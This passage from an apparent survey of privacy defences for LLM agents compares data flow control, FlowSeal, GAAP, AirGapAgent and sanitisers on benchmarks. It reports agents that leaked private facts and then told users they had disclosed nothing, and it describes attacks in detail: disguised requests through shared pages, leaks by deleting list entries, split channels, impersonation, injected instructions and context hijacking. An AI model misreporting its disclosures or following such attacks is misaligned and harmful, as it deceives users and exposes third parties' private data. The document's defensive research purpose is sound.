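| AgentLeak | 2,000 | −66.9 | Not measured |
| WildClawBench, safety tasks | 10 | −25 | +8 |

The WildClawBench figures are weak evidence, since there were only ten tasks and one of the models could not operate the agent software.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of whether a defence leaves the agent useful. *AgentDyn* points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require replanning, and the agent has to follow some instructions from outside sources, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent calls any tools, completed none of them.

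With the model Qwen3 235B, data flow control completed 61% of AgentDyn tasks and no attack succeeded. Of the nine other defences that Summers and colleagues ran, six stopped most attacks but completed few tasks, and three did little to stop attacks. Data flow control blocked every attack by using both exact rules and a language model that looked for hidden instructions, because AgentDyn often puts an attack in the same document as information the agent needs.

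Li and colleagues call these attacks relatively weak against the newest models. Summers and colleagues left out closed models because attacks like those in AgentDojo, AgentDyn and WildClawBench consistently failed against them. The results therefore do not show that the defence makes the most capable agents safer.

AgentLeak is the most relevant benchmark for harmful text, but it did not score task success, so an agent could do well by saying very little. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of a patient's recent visit and advice on follow-up. The reply may repeat only one of the record's 14 fields, the date of the visit. The names in the record do not match the patient in the request, so a short reply may be right here, but a justified refusal and a useless answer would get the same score.

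The rule in that scenario also looks only for exact text. It stores the patient's medications as one list, so a reply that named a single drug would pass. Summers and colleagues do not say whether their score counted reworded leaks. If it counted only exact matches, the rule and the score would have missed the same reworded leaks, and the true reduction would be smaller than 66.9 points.

### Telling the agent why it was blocked

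Summers and colleagues also used AgentDyn and Qwen3 235B to compare three responses to a broken rule. The changes are in percentage points, relative to no defence.

| When the agent breaks a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The software ends the task | −36.2 |
| The agent reads "You have violated a security policy" and tries again | −10.5 |
| The agent reads a message about the specific rule and tries again | +6.5 |

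Almost no attacks succeeded under any of the three, so the blocking provided the security, and the message determined how useful the agent remained. Ending the task reduced usefulness so much because most runs broke a rule at least once. Ang and colleagues similarly argue for explaining blocks, because a bare rejection gives an agent little information when thousands of rules may apply. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which also returns guidance with each block.

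Some of the gain may have come from advice on the task itself. When a user asks for a smart watch and the agent tries to send money to an account, the retry message tells it to buy the watch through the shopping cart instead. Claude Opus 4.8, probably a more capable model than the agent, wrote these messages in advance. Giving the agent the same advice without the rules could separate the two effects, but the paper does not test this.

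Feedback can also help someone extract a secret. A user could ask the agent to repeat a guess at a patient's diagnosis. If the rule blocks only the true diagnosis, a refusal confirms the guess. An operator can reduce this risk by withholding every diagnosis from that user, correct or not.

### Who writes the rules, and what they leave out

Each task in these tests needed its own rules, and Opus 4.8 wrote most of them. Summers and colleagues corrected its rules for ten tasks by hand, then gave it 6 to 12 examples per benchmark to guide the rest. They checked the results but acknowledge that some rules may be too strict, irrelevant or missing. Overly strict rules made one model, Kimi K2.5, complete fewer AgentDojo tasks than it did with no defence.

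The smart watch task shows how a model can get the rules wrong. Opus 4.8 had instructions not to block web browsing by default if the user had not named a site, but it wrote one rule that blocked all browsing and another that blocked all web forms.

The instructions also leave gaps. They limit each email rule to the main recipient, because the software cannot yet handle lists of copied and hidden recipients. In the ZoneClaw test, such a rule would have allowed the email to Sarah that included the attacker as a hidden recipient. Under the instructions, rules check an email's destination but not its content, so an assistant could still mention a diagnosis in a permitted letter to a landlord.

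None of the six rules for the smart watch task applies to the final reply, although the system has a table for it. If a web page led the agent to recommend diet pills in that reply, no rule would apply to the text. Treating the reply as a call lets the operator check it, but someone still has to write a rule for each harm.

The paper's rules cover tool inputs and final replies. Its design would allow checks on other tables, and the AgentDyn set-up includes one for prompts to subordinate agents, but the paper gives no rules for messages between agents, shared memory, logs or reasoning traces. It reports the AgentLeak results as an average over single-agent and multi-agent tests, so we can't tell how much leaked through each channel. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, recommends monitoring database queries, tool inputs, memory writes and messages between agents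 as well as the output. It finds that nobody can yet guarantee that a privacy policy is enforced across an agent's whole workflow.

Blocking a reply can leave a copy of the private data behind. By the time the software withholds the reply with Jake's number, the model has already written it. If the operator keeps full transcripts, the number is in the log.

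## Checking what an action gives away: FlowSeal

The rule that blocked Jake's social security number searched for exact text, so it would miss the same fact in other words. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which compares meaning instead. Before an agent sends anything to an outsider, a separate language model receives the private records and the proposed text and decides whether the text gives any of them away.

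Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to defend against an attacker who writes to someone's personal agent, or shares a document with it, until the agent reveals private facts. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system. Shim and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably guard those facts while it is judging a conversation that the attacker is helping to write.

### The limits of privacy instructions

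The usual defence is to tell the agent to protect privacy, and models generally understand what that means. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with such an instruction. It recognised private details as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but leaked some in 33.1% of cases when it had a task to finish. Its written reasoning was mostly about the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

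Wang and colleagues then had models list who was sending what to whom, and judge whether each item was acceptable to share, before acting. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33% to 8%. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases. In 18 of them it had wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable, and in 11 it had correctly judged it unacceptable but leaked anyway.

More forceful wording in a privacy instruction can increase leakage. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a program that guesses a secret number from a model's responses. It guessed 64% of the digits correctly when Claude Opus 4.6 had a long, formal policy against disclosure, but only 5% when the policy was a single line (chance is 10%). Most of the models that leaked showed this pattern. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) found that privacy prompts reduced open disclosure but did little to stop a reader from inferring facts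 by combining what the agent did share.

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, had a model improve the instructions automatically. The model alternated between writing instructions for an attacking agent and for a defending agent that had to stop the attack. The attackers progressed from plain requests to false claims of consent, and then to messages that impersonated the person whose data they wanted. The resulting defence told the agent to act as a state machine, following fixed steps. When someone requests information, the agent checks who is asking and contacts the data's owner. It shares nothing until the owner agrees from their own account.

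This worked well against the attacks it had evolved to stop. In Shim and colleagues' tests, impersonation attacks extracted only 1.9% of private items. But the procedure starts only when the agent receives a request for information, and the model decides what counts as one, so an attacker can avoid the identity check by making the request look like something else.

### Three disguised requests

In Shim and colleagues' example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnoses. Mark's ex-wife, Emily, wants them but is not entitled to them.

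Emily can disguise the request as shared work by creating a page in Notion, an app for shared documents, and inviting Jane to add professional notes to a blank section. The agent writes the diagnoses there. In one run, the agent reasoned that the task was internal coordination and did not seem to need the consent procedure.

She can also list true and invented facts about Mark on her page and ask the agent to remove the ones that do not match its records.

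Or she can split the request between two channels. She emails the agent asking it to reply only with the word "completed", and uses a shared page to ask for the details of Mark's case. The email exchange contains nothing private, and the agent does not connect that exchange with what it writes on the page.

### A leak without a sensitive sentence

In the clean-up, the agent can reveal Mark's diagnoses just by deleting text. Suppose Emily lists ten conditions and the agent deletes the seven Mark doesn't have. Emily typed the three that remain, so an output filter would have no new text to inspect. The finished page can carry up to ten bits of information about Mark, one for each condition kept or deleted. Emily has to guess the right conditions in advance, but a list of common diagnoses is short.

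Web agents leak private information in much the same way through what they click. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents look up a private fact on one website and then do an ordinary task on another, and told them not to give any website the user's personal details. In one task, the agent read a trade union's membership list and then registered the user for a community event. It could register through the union or without naming an organisation, and both worked equally well. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions, which disclosed the affiliation to the event's website.

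Shahriar and colleagues define this kind of leak by comparing probabilities. Let *o* be an action that the second website can observe, and let *s* and *s*′ be two possible values of the secret. Choices leak information if, with the page, the task and everything else the website knows held fixed, some *o* has

Pr(*o* | *s*) ≠ Pr(*o* | *s*′).

Across six models, agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When they had learned a different fact, they chose that same option only 1.2% of the time, so a general preference for certain options does not explain the result. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent noted that it must not share the fact, but it gave the fact away in more than half of those. After about a third of the leaks, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. The websites were simple and artificial, so rates on real ones may differ.

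In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested agents running older models on real shopping sites. The agents overshared about five times as often through clicks and navigation as through typed text. Privacy instructions did not remove the problem and sometimes made it worse.

### How FlowSeal checks an outgoing call

FlowSeal starts with a register of private records. Each entry has the record's text, category and owner, and the people who may receive it. The owner can fill in the register, or software can derive it from email senders, contact lists and document permissions. The agent can see which records exist and who owns them, but not their text.

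Software outside the model tracks what the agent reads by scanning the result of each call that fetches data for registered records. If the agent writes a summary of several records, the summary inherits the restrictions on all of them. FlowSeal also treats every registered record as already read when a run begins. This is cautious, but it means the tracking adds little beyond covering new summaries.

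When the agent tries to write or share something, an interceptor, which is also ordinary software, pauses the call and extracts the recipient and the content. It allows the call if the data's owner has approved the recipient and blocks it if the owner has blacklisted them. Most outsiders are in neither group, so the interceptor collects the records they are not authorised to receive and passes these to the content checker with the proposed output.

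The content checker is a separate call to a language model that does not include the conversation. It is instructed to block any output that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record. It returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could itself disclose protected information.

In the shared-work example, the interceptor blocks the agent's first attempt to fill in Emily's page. The agent then writes a vague sentence about standard wellness protocols, and the interceptor allows it. The software also notifies a blocked agent that it can ask Mark for permission. If Emily only wants general advice on supporting Mark as a co-parent, the checker finds nothing from his records in the reply and lets it through.

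This comparison would also work for the bank's agent. If the register included Alice's balance, the checker could distinguish a message that reveals her balance to Ben from one about his own £40 fee.

In the tests, FlowSeal raised the number of model calls per run from about 47 to 57 and the running time by 37%. The added cost was less than two cents.

### What the confidentiality theorem guarantees

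Shim and colleagues express the release rule with three labels, from lowest to highest: ⊥ for outside recipients, "agent" for the agent's working memory after it has read a private record, and ⊤ for the private records themselves. If ℓ(*x*) is the label of *x*, the agent may send content *c* to destination *d* only if

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE,

where ⊑ means "is no higher than" and declassify is the content checker.

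FlowSeal proves that the agent can never send content derived from a private record to a destination labelled ⊥ unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. Every outgoing call has to satisfy the rule, and anything the agent writes after reading a private record has a label above ⊥, so only a SAFE answer can release it to an outsider.

The theorem guarantees that the check will happen but not that its answer will be correct, so protection against outsiders still depends on a language model's judgement. FlowSeal makes that judgement easier by giving the model a narrow question and keeping most of the attacker's story away from it.

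The guarantee also assumes that the interceptor recognises every call that sends data. In the published algorithm, any call that the developer has not classified as reading, writing or sharing runs without a check. If a tool for deleting page entries is left unclassified, the clean-up leak can still happen. Even if the tool is classified, the call may contain only an entry's number, so the checker would also need the page as it will look after the deletion. Clicks on a website raise the same problem, and Shim and colleagues did not test them.

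Other designs give the model less power over releases. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a classifier can veto a release or refer it for a further decision, but cannot approve one. In *SafeFlow* (2026), the model only extracts evidence in a fixed format, and written rules determine whether to allow the release. A mistaken SAFE would matter less in such systems, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate which messages are harmless.

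### Leaks and completed tasks

The main tests used 105 scenarios, each run three times. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and another model judged what had leaked. The table shows item-level leakage, the share of private items the agent disclosed, averaged over scenarios.

| Attack | State-machine instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the data's owner | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
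| Clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The paper's text gives 38.5% instead of 43.8% for the two-channel attack, but this doesn't affect the comparison. FlowSeal's leakage ranged from 0% to 3.3% across all attacks, including those adapted from other benchmarks. Results for the shared-work attack were similar when the agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but all of these models are now old.

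FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the other defences, a simple instruction to verify consent, completed 75.9% but leaked 13% to 55% of private items under the three new attacks. The state machine's extra steps made it better at stopping impersonation but worse at almost everything else. It completed only 44.7% of harmless tasks and leaked more than the simple instruction under all three attacks.

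Shim and colleagues also changed one part of FlowSeal at a time and repeated the shared-work attack.

| Version of FlowSeal | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker approves everything | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker blocks everything | 1.3% | 0% |

The interceptor alone did little to reduce leakage, which was almost as high with a checker that approved everything as with no interceptor. A checker that blocked everything made the agent useless, partly because the simulated owners ignored every request for consent. So most of the benefit came from a model that could distinguish harmless messages from revealing ones, and the interceptor ensured that every message went through that model.

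The harmless tasks did not require private information, so the 72.4% does not measure how well FlowSeal handles proper disclosures. In a separate test, the data's owner agreed whenever the agent asked, and sharing the records was the right outcome. FlowSeal shared only 32.7% of them, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested, and its agent asked for consent less often. For example, an assistant might never ask a patient for permission to send a diagnosis to a new doctor, even if the patient wants it sent.

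The low leak rates were also measured against attacks that targeted the agent, and a determined attacker would target the checker next. Shim and colleagues report that the checker's main weakness is paraphrases. They also suggest that, because the checker judges one output at a time, an attacker could split one fact over several messages, like the ten questions about receipts.

The design does not cover prompt injection. Shim and colleagues leave that to other tools and to newer models, which resist it better. However, instructions copied into the proposed output could manipulate the checker, as they can any model that judges text, so an operator would also need to test the checker against injection.

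### The test on live accounts

Shim and colleagues repeated the clean-up attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts, using invented people. They compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, Wang and colleagues' method for judging each disclosure before acting. PrivacyChecker leaked 34.7% of private items, and FlowSeal leaked none.

In the run they describe in detail, Emily's page described the disclosure as medical treatment coordination. PrivacyChecker accepted that description and approved the disclosure. Its verdict was only advice, so the agent could have gone ahead even if PrivacyChecker had refused. FlowSeal blocked the write because Mark had not consented.

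The test shows that FlowSeal can work with real services, but it is weaker evidence about silent deletion. In the detailed run, the agent copied Mark's diagnoses into a new list of verified entries, so there was text to compare with the records. The scoring also counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed a paraphrase under either defence.

### How FlowSeal checked conversational replies

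FlowSeal intercepts tool calls, so a plain-text reply from the agent would bypass it. Yet Shim and colleagues report 3.3% leakage on ConVerse, a benchmark of conversations between agents that they say has no tool calls.

In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) had a user's assistant talk to an outside agent, representing a travel company, estate agent or insurer, that asked for more information than it needed. One such agent asked about a home buyer's retirement plans, supposedly to find a suitable property. Between 37% and 88% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the assistant's model. The original benchmark simulates tools for email, calendars and banking, but the private facts leak through the conversation. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) explains that ConVerse's software separates the assistant's messages to the outside agent from its tool calls.

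Shim and colleagues moved 571 of the 611 privacy scenarios into the simulator from their main tests, where everyone communicates through messaging apps. To answer the outside agent, the assistant had to call a messaging function with a recipient and a body, and the interceptor checked that call like any other. Data flow control similarly makes the agent finish through the Done tool.

The ConVerse result is therefore good evidence that the checker can judge conversational text, but it doesn't show that FlowSeal protects a chatbot that returns its final reply directly. The bank's agent, for example, would have to send its reply to Ben through the interceptor before FlowSeal could check it.

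One of the leaks in these runs was a health detail that nobody had entered in the register, so the checker had nothing to compare it with.

### The disagreement over FIDES

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues publish, the program that runs the agent compares each tool call's labels with the policy and aborts if the call breaks it, without involving the model in the decision. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also calls the method deterministic. Shim and colleagues instead write that all of FIDES's policy enforcement is "performed by the LLM backend", which would make it vulnerable to their attacks.

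Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, because it had a different purpose and did not fit their test software. The published algorithm supports Costa and colleagues' account.

FIDES should even stop the clean-up, if the labels were right and the policy treated edits to a shared page as messages to its readers. Once the main model has read Mark's records, its choice of entries to delete carries a label that excludes Emily, so FIDES would block the edit whatever it contained. The same rule would block a message to Emily with general advice on co-parenting. FIDES can sometimes avoid this by hiding the records from the main model. FlowSeal lets the model read them and relies on the checker to recognise that the advice is harmless.

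## Keeping private data out of the model: GAAP

If FlowSeal's agent had never received Mark's records, it could not have repeated them. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant built on that principle. The system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), keeps the user's private data in one store and the user's permissions in another. By default, the model cannot read the private values or change the permissions. The model writes a program that refers to private data by name, and GAAP runs the program and fills in the values.

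### Checking in for a flight

In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to check in online for a flight to Washington, D.C. The airline asks for a date of birth and a rewards number.

| Step | What happens | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asks for check-in without typing any private values | The request, descriptions of the tools, and the names of stored items, such as "date of birth" |
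| Program | The model writes Python code that looks up the items and contacts the airline | Its own code |
| Lookup | The code needs a rewards number that is not in the store, so GAAP asks the user to enter it | Only the name of the item |
| Permission | GAAP finds no rule about giving these items to this airline, pauses and asks the user | Nothing new |
| Release | The user agrees, and the code sends the values to the airline | Nothing new |
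| Result | The airline's answer goes back to the code | Nothing, unless the code passes the answer to the model and the user permits that |

GAAP saves the user's answer about the airline. At the next check-in, it asks only about items the airline has not received before, such as a new confirmation number. A user can also allow a release only once or withdraw a permission later.

The user has to keep private details out of the request, because GAAP treats the request as public. For example, someone who wants to know whether they can vote should write "given my age", not "as a 20-year-old". The names of stored items are public too, so an item called "HIV medication" would reveal a diagnosis whatever its value.

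### What GAAP guarantees

GAAP assumes an attacker who reads everything the model receives, controls everything it writes, and runs some or all of the outside services. GAAP guarantees that this attacker learns no private data except what the user has permitted the model's provider or those services to receive. The guarantee therefore covers prompt injection, a dishonest provider, and a model that makes mistakes.

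Before the program runs, ordinary software analyses which private items could reach each tool call. Let *L* be the set of items that may have contributed to a call, and *e* the outside party that would receive it. GAAP makes the call only if the user has permitted the pair

(*d*, *e*) for every item *d* in *L*.

No model takes part in that decision, but GAAP's protection still depends on other conditions. The analysis must find every route by which data can reach a call, even when a manipulated model wrote the code to hide them. The code must be able to reach the network only through calls that GAAP intercepts. The user's computer, where Stanley and colleagues expect GAAP to run in most cases, must be secure.

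GAAP depends most on the user's answers, and a permission can cover more than the user intended. In one test task, the agent emails a list of feedback scores from a file. GAAP prompts the user for permission to share the file's contents with the recipient. If the user agrees, thinking only of the scores, a manipulated agent could also send the students' comments without breaking any rule.

### Data that comes back later

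An outside service can return data that the user gave it earlier. If the agent asks the airline for a check-in confirmation a week later, the answer may include the user's passport number. A system that discarded its labels after each task would not recognise the number as private.

GAAP keeps a permanent disclosure log of which items it has sent to which parties. When a party *e* returns an answer, GAAP labels it with the call that produced it and with

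*D*(*e*) \ *N*(*e*),

where *D*(*e*) is everything the log shows *e* has received and *N*(*e*) is what *e* is known never to return. The check on the next call then covers those items too. In one demonstration, the user had allowed the agent to copy a secret file into a remote database and then forgotten about it. When the agent later tried to email results from the database, GAAP asked whether the recipient could have the secret file.

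GAAP needs someone to annotate each service with the data it never returns. For example, a food-ordering service may repeat the order but not the password. The annotations also identify the outside party. For email, this is the recipient's address, so permission to write to one person does not extend to everyone. Stanley and colleagues wrote annotations for ten tool servers and hope that volunteers will publish and check more. A wrong annotation could let data through, while a missing one makes GAAP fall back on the most cautious assumption and ask broader questions.

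The log doesn't record data that the user gave a service without going through GAAP. If the service returns that data in an answer, GAAP labels the answer only with the call it came from. GAAP can still ask the user before passing the answer on, but the question will be less specific.

### One barrier for many channels

Filters and label checks have to cover each channel separately, but a model that never received the data cannot put it in a reply, a message to another agent, a reasoning trace or a saved note. AgentLeak's scheduling agent could not have sent a complete medical record to another agent if it had received only the fact that a record existed.

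However, the program the model wrote does handle real values and could, for example, save a social security number to a file. GAAP treats a file as an outside party, so it checks the write and labels the file's contents when a later task reads them.

GAAP's disclosure log also contains private data, because it stores the values sent in each call. This makes it a good record of who received what, but it needs the same protection as the private store.

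### Tasks that require reading

A program can compare a date of birth with the voting age, or calculate a patient's kidney function from laboratory results, without a model seeing the data. It cannot summarise a letter, judge whether a complaint is fair, or advise the patient whether to have an operation.

Another example in the paper shows a limit of this approach. A user wants to send an annual report to a manager, and the code must first check whether the report is complete. It can send the report to a quarantined model that returns only yes or no. If numbers are missing, the code can pass the whole report to the main model, which then writes a new program. In both cases, GAAP requires the user's permission before the model reads the report, and the task stops if the user refuses. Once the user agrees, the model has the text and can repeat it like any other model. GAAP still checks the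 tool calls in the new program, but it cannot control what the model's provider does with the report.

Two other systems hide only some details of a text from the model. *SlotGuard* (2026) replaces private values with placeholders before the conversation leaves the user's computer, and puts the values back before a tool runs. Its placeholders keep the type and position of each value, because a bare "API_KEY" leaves the model with too little context to plan a valid call. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that also masks values when they reappear in later tool results. A model could summarise a hospital letter with the patient's name masked this way, but the summary would have to include the diagnosis.

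Facts derived from private data can also be sensitive. One of GAAP's test tasks is to find the living US president closest in age to the user and email someone a city name and some weather details, without revealing the user's age. The choice of president already gives a rough idea of that age. GAAP's labels can mark the email as derived from the user's age, but they only let GAAP ask whether the recipient may have the age. A user who agrees so that the harmless email can be sent has therefore also permitted sending the exact age.

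An agent's choice of action can also reveal a private fact, as when an agent cancelled a dinner because of sales figures. Stanley and colleagues describe an attack in which a file contains instructions for the agent to make one tool call if the user has diabetes and a different one if not. Neither call contains the diagnosis. To prevent this kind of leak, a system has to label each call with both the private facts it contains and those that determined whether the agent made it.

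### Text shown to the user

GAAP checks the inputs to tool calls, but Stanley and colleagues describe no check on text that the program displays to the user. This makes sense for an assistant with one user, since that user is allowed to see all of their own data.

GAAP would not protect the bank's customers if they shared one copy of it, because the program could display Alice's balance to Ben even though the model never saw the balance. The bank would need a separate copy for each customer, or a messaging tool that treats the customer as an outside party so that GAAP checks the answer. A message to a colleague or a group chat normally goes through such a tool already.

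A manipulated model could also leak data through displayed text, as in EchoLeak, by writing a program that puts a private value into an image address. GAAP's prototype runs in a command-line window, which is unlikely to load images, but a graphical chat window might.

GAAP is not designed to protect the accuracy of the agent's text or its choice of actions. An injected instruction can still make the agent order the wrong meal or give bad advice, as long as no private data goes to the wrong party.

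### Results

Stanley and colleagues built 20 tasks, such as ordering food and sending a business card, with 48 tools. They ran three attacks on agents that used GPT-5, now an old model. The first told the agent to add the user's social security number to every tool call. The second told it to add the user's phone number to every email, and the third told it to use the social security number wherever it needed the phone number. They compared GAAP with an unprotected agent, with a model that judged each call, and with Conseca, in which an isolated model writes rules for the agent's tool calls. The attack columns give the share of applicable tasks in which the attack succeeded.

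| System | Number added to every call | Phone number in emails | Numbers swapped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Model as judge | 15% | Some | 100% | 75% |
| Conseca | 0% | Some | 100% | 72% |
| GAAP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The swap applied to only two tasks, but it shows the advantage of labels. A social security number in place of a phone number looks like an ordinary string of digits, and both defences that relied on a model's judgement approved it. GAAP's labels recorded which stored item the digits came from.

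GAAP's effect on usefulness was larger in AgentDojo, where it completed 64.6% of tasks, compared with 80.1% for the unprotected agent. CaMeL, which also turns a request into a program, completed 64.6% with one attempt per task and 71.0% when it could rewrite a failed program up to ten times. The paper's claim that GAAP has no significant impact on usefulness fits the paper's own 20 tasks better than this benchmark. The AgentDojo results also don't show how well GAAP protects privacy, because Stanley and colleagues left out the benchmark's attacks, which mostly try to make an agent take wrong actions.

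Over the 20 tasks, GAAP interrupted the user 39 times, or about twice per task, while Conseca asked about five times. Without saved permissions, GAAP would have interrupted 58 times. GAAP's questions name the data and the recipient, so they are easier to judge than a request to run a shell command. But the tests did not measure how well people answer them. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every prompt, and with GAAP a careless approval stays in force until the user withdraws it.

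GAAP took 13% longer than the unprotected agent on average and cost slightly less to run.

### AirGapAgent and earlier data minimisation

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving a model less data before GAAP did. It splits an assistant into two models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's whole profile and the task, such as booking a restaurant table, and picks out the fields the task needs. The second talks to the restaurant and has only those fields. The minimiser never reads the restaurant's messages, so they can't make it release more. If the restaurant has a good reason to ask for something else, the agent can refer the request to the user.

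Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this against "context hijacking", in which the other party invents a situation to make disclosure seem justified. One message claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. An ordinary assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the fields it should not share when the questions were plain and 45% under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97% in both cases. Under attack, AirGapAgent supplied 87% of the fields that were appropriate to share, compared with 98% for the ordinary assistant.

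These results come from invented profiles and very old models, and a Gemini model decided which fields were appropriate to share. AirGapAgent depended heavily on a clear description of the task. When the description was as broad as "health care", the share of private fields it withheld fell from 97% to 69% on the full set of questions, even without an attack. The second model could also guess withheld fields from permitted ones, such as a name or gender from an email address.

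AirGapAgent relies on a model to choose which data to share, and that model reads all of the data. GAAP leaves the choice to the user and shows its models no stored values without permission. This gives the user more work but avoids relying on a model that may choose badly. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searched for the smallest disclosure that kept a model's answer useful, then asked models to predict it. Models of all sizes predicted it poorly and tended to share too much.

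### Generalising details in outgoing calls

GAAP's permissions are yes or no, which is awkward when a service needs only part of a value. In *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) give the example of a user who asks a home assistant for the weather at their doctor's office. The assistant runs on the user's own hardware, but it sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. Their sanitiser, which runs on a small, cheap computer called a Raspberry Pi, makes such details more general before a request leaves the house. They call their results preliminary and give no figures.

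Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, measured a similar program. In 20 everyday tasks, three older models included unnecessary private data in 81% to 88% of tool calls, and in 36% to 76% when they had instructions to protect privacy. ToolMinimize scores each call by adding up

*S* × *E* × *N*

over the private details it finds, where *S* is the detail's sensitivity from 1 to 4, *E* is how exposed the data is at the receiving service, from 0.2 to 1, and *N* is 1 if the tool does not need the detail and 0 if it does. A weather request with a cancer hospital's name, street address and postcode scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", which scores 0.

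Over 307 calls, the program reduced the average score by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. But the score includes only details that the program detects, and its standard version found just 44% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. When Li and Xu ran 20 rewritten tasks against mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests, and the program had removed the destination address from each.

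A sanitiser of this kind needs no stored permissions and does not interrupt the user for every new service. But it acts after the model has read the data, so it has no effect on what the model writes in a reply, a reasoning trace or a saved memory. Used with GAAP, it could reduce what a permission reveals, so that a user who shares a location with the weather service would disclose a city instead of a hospital.
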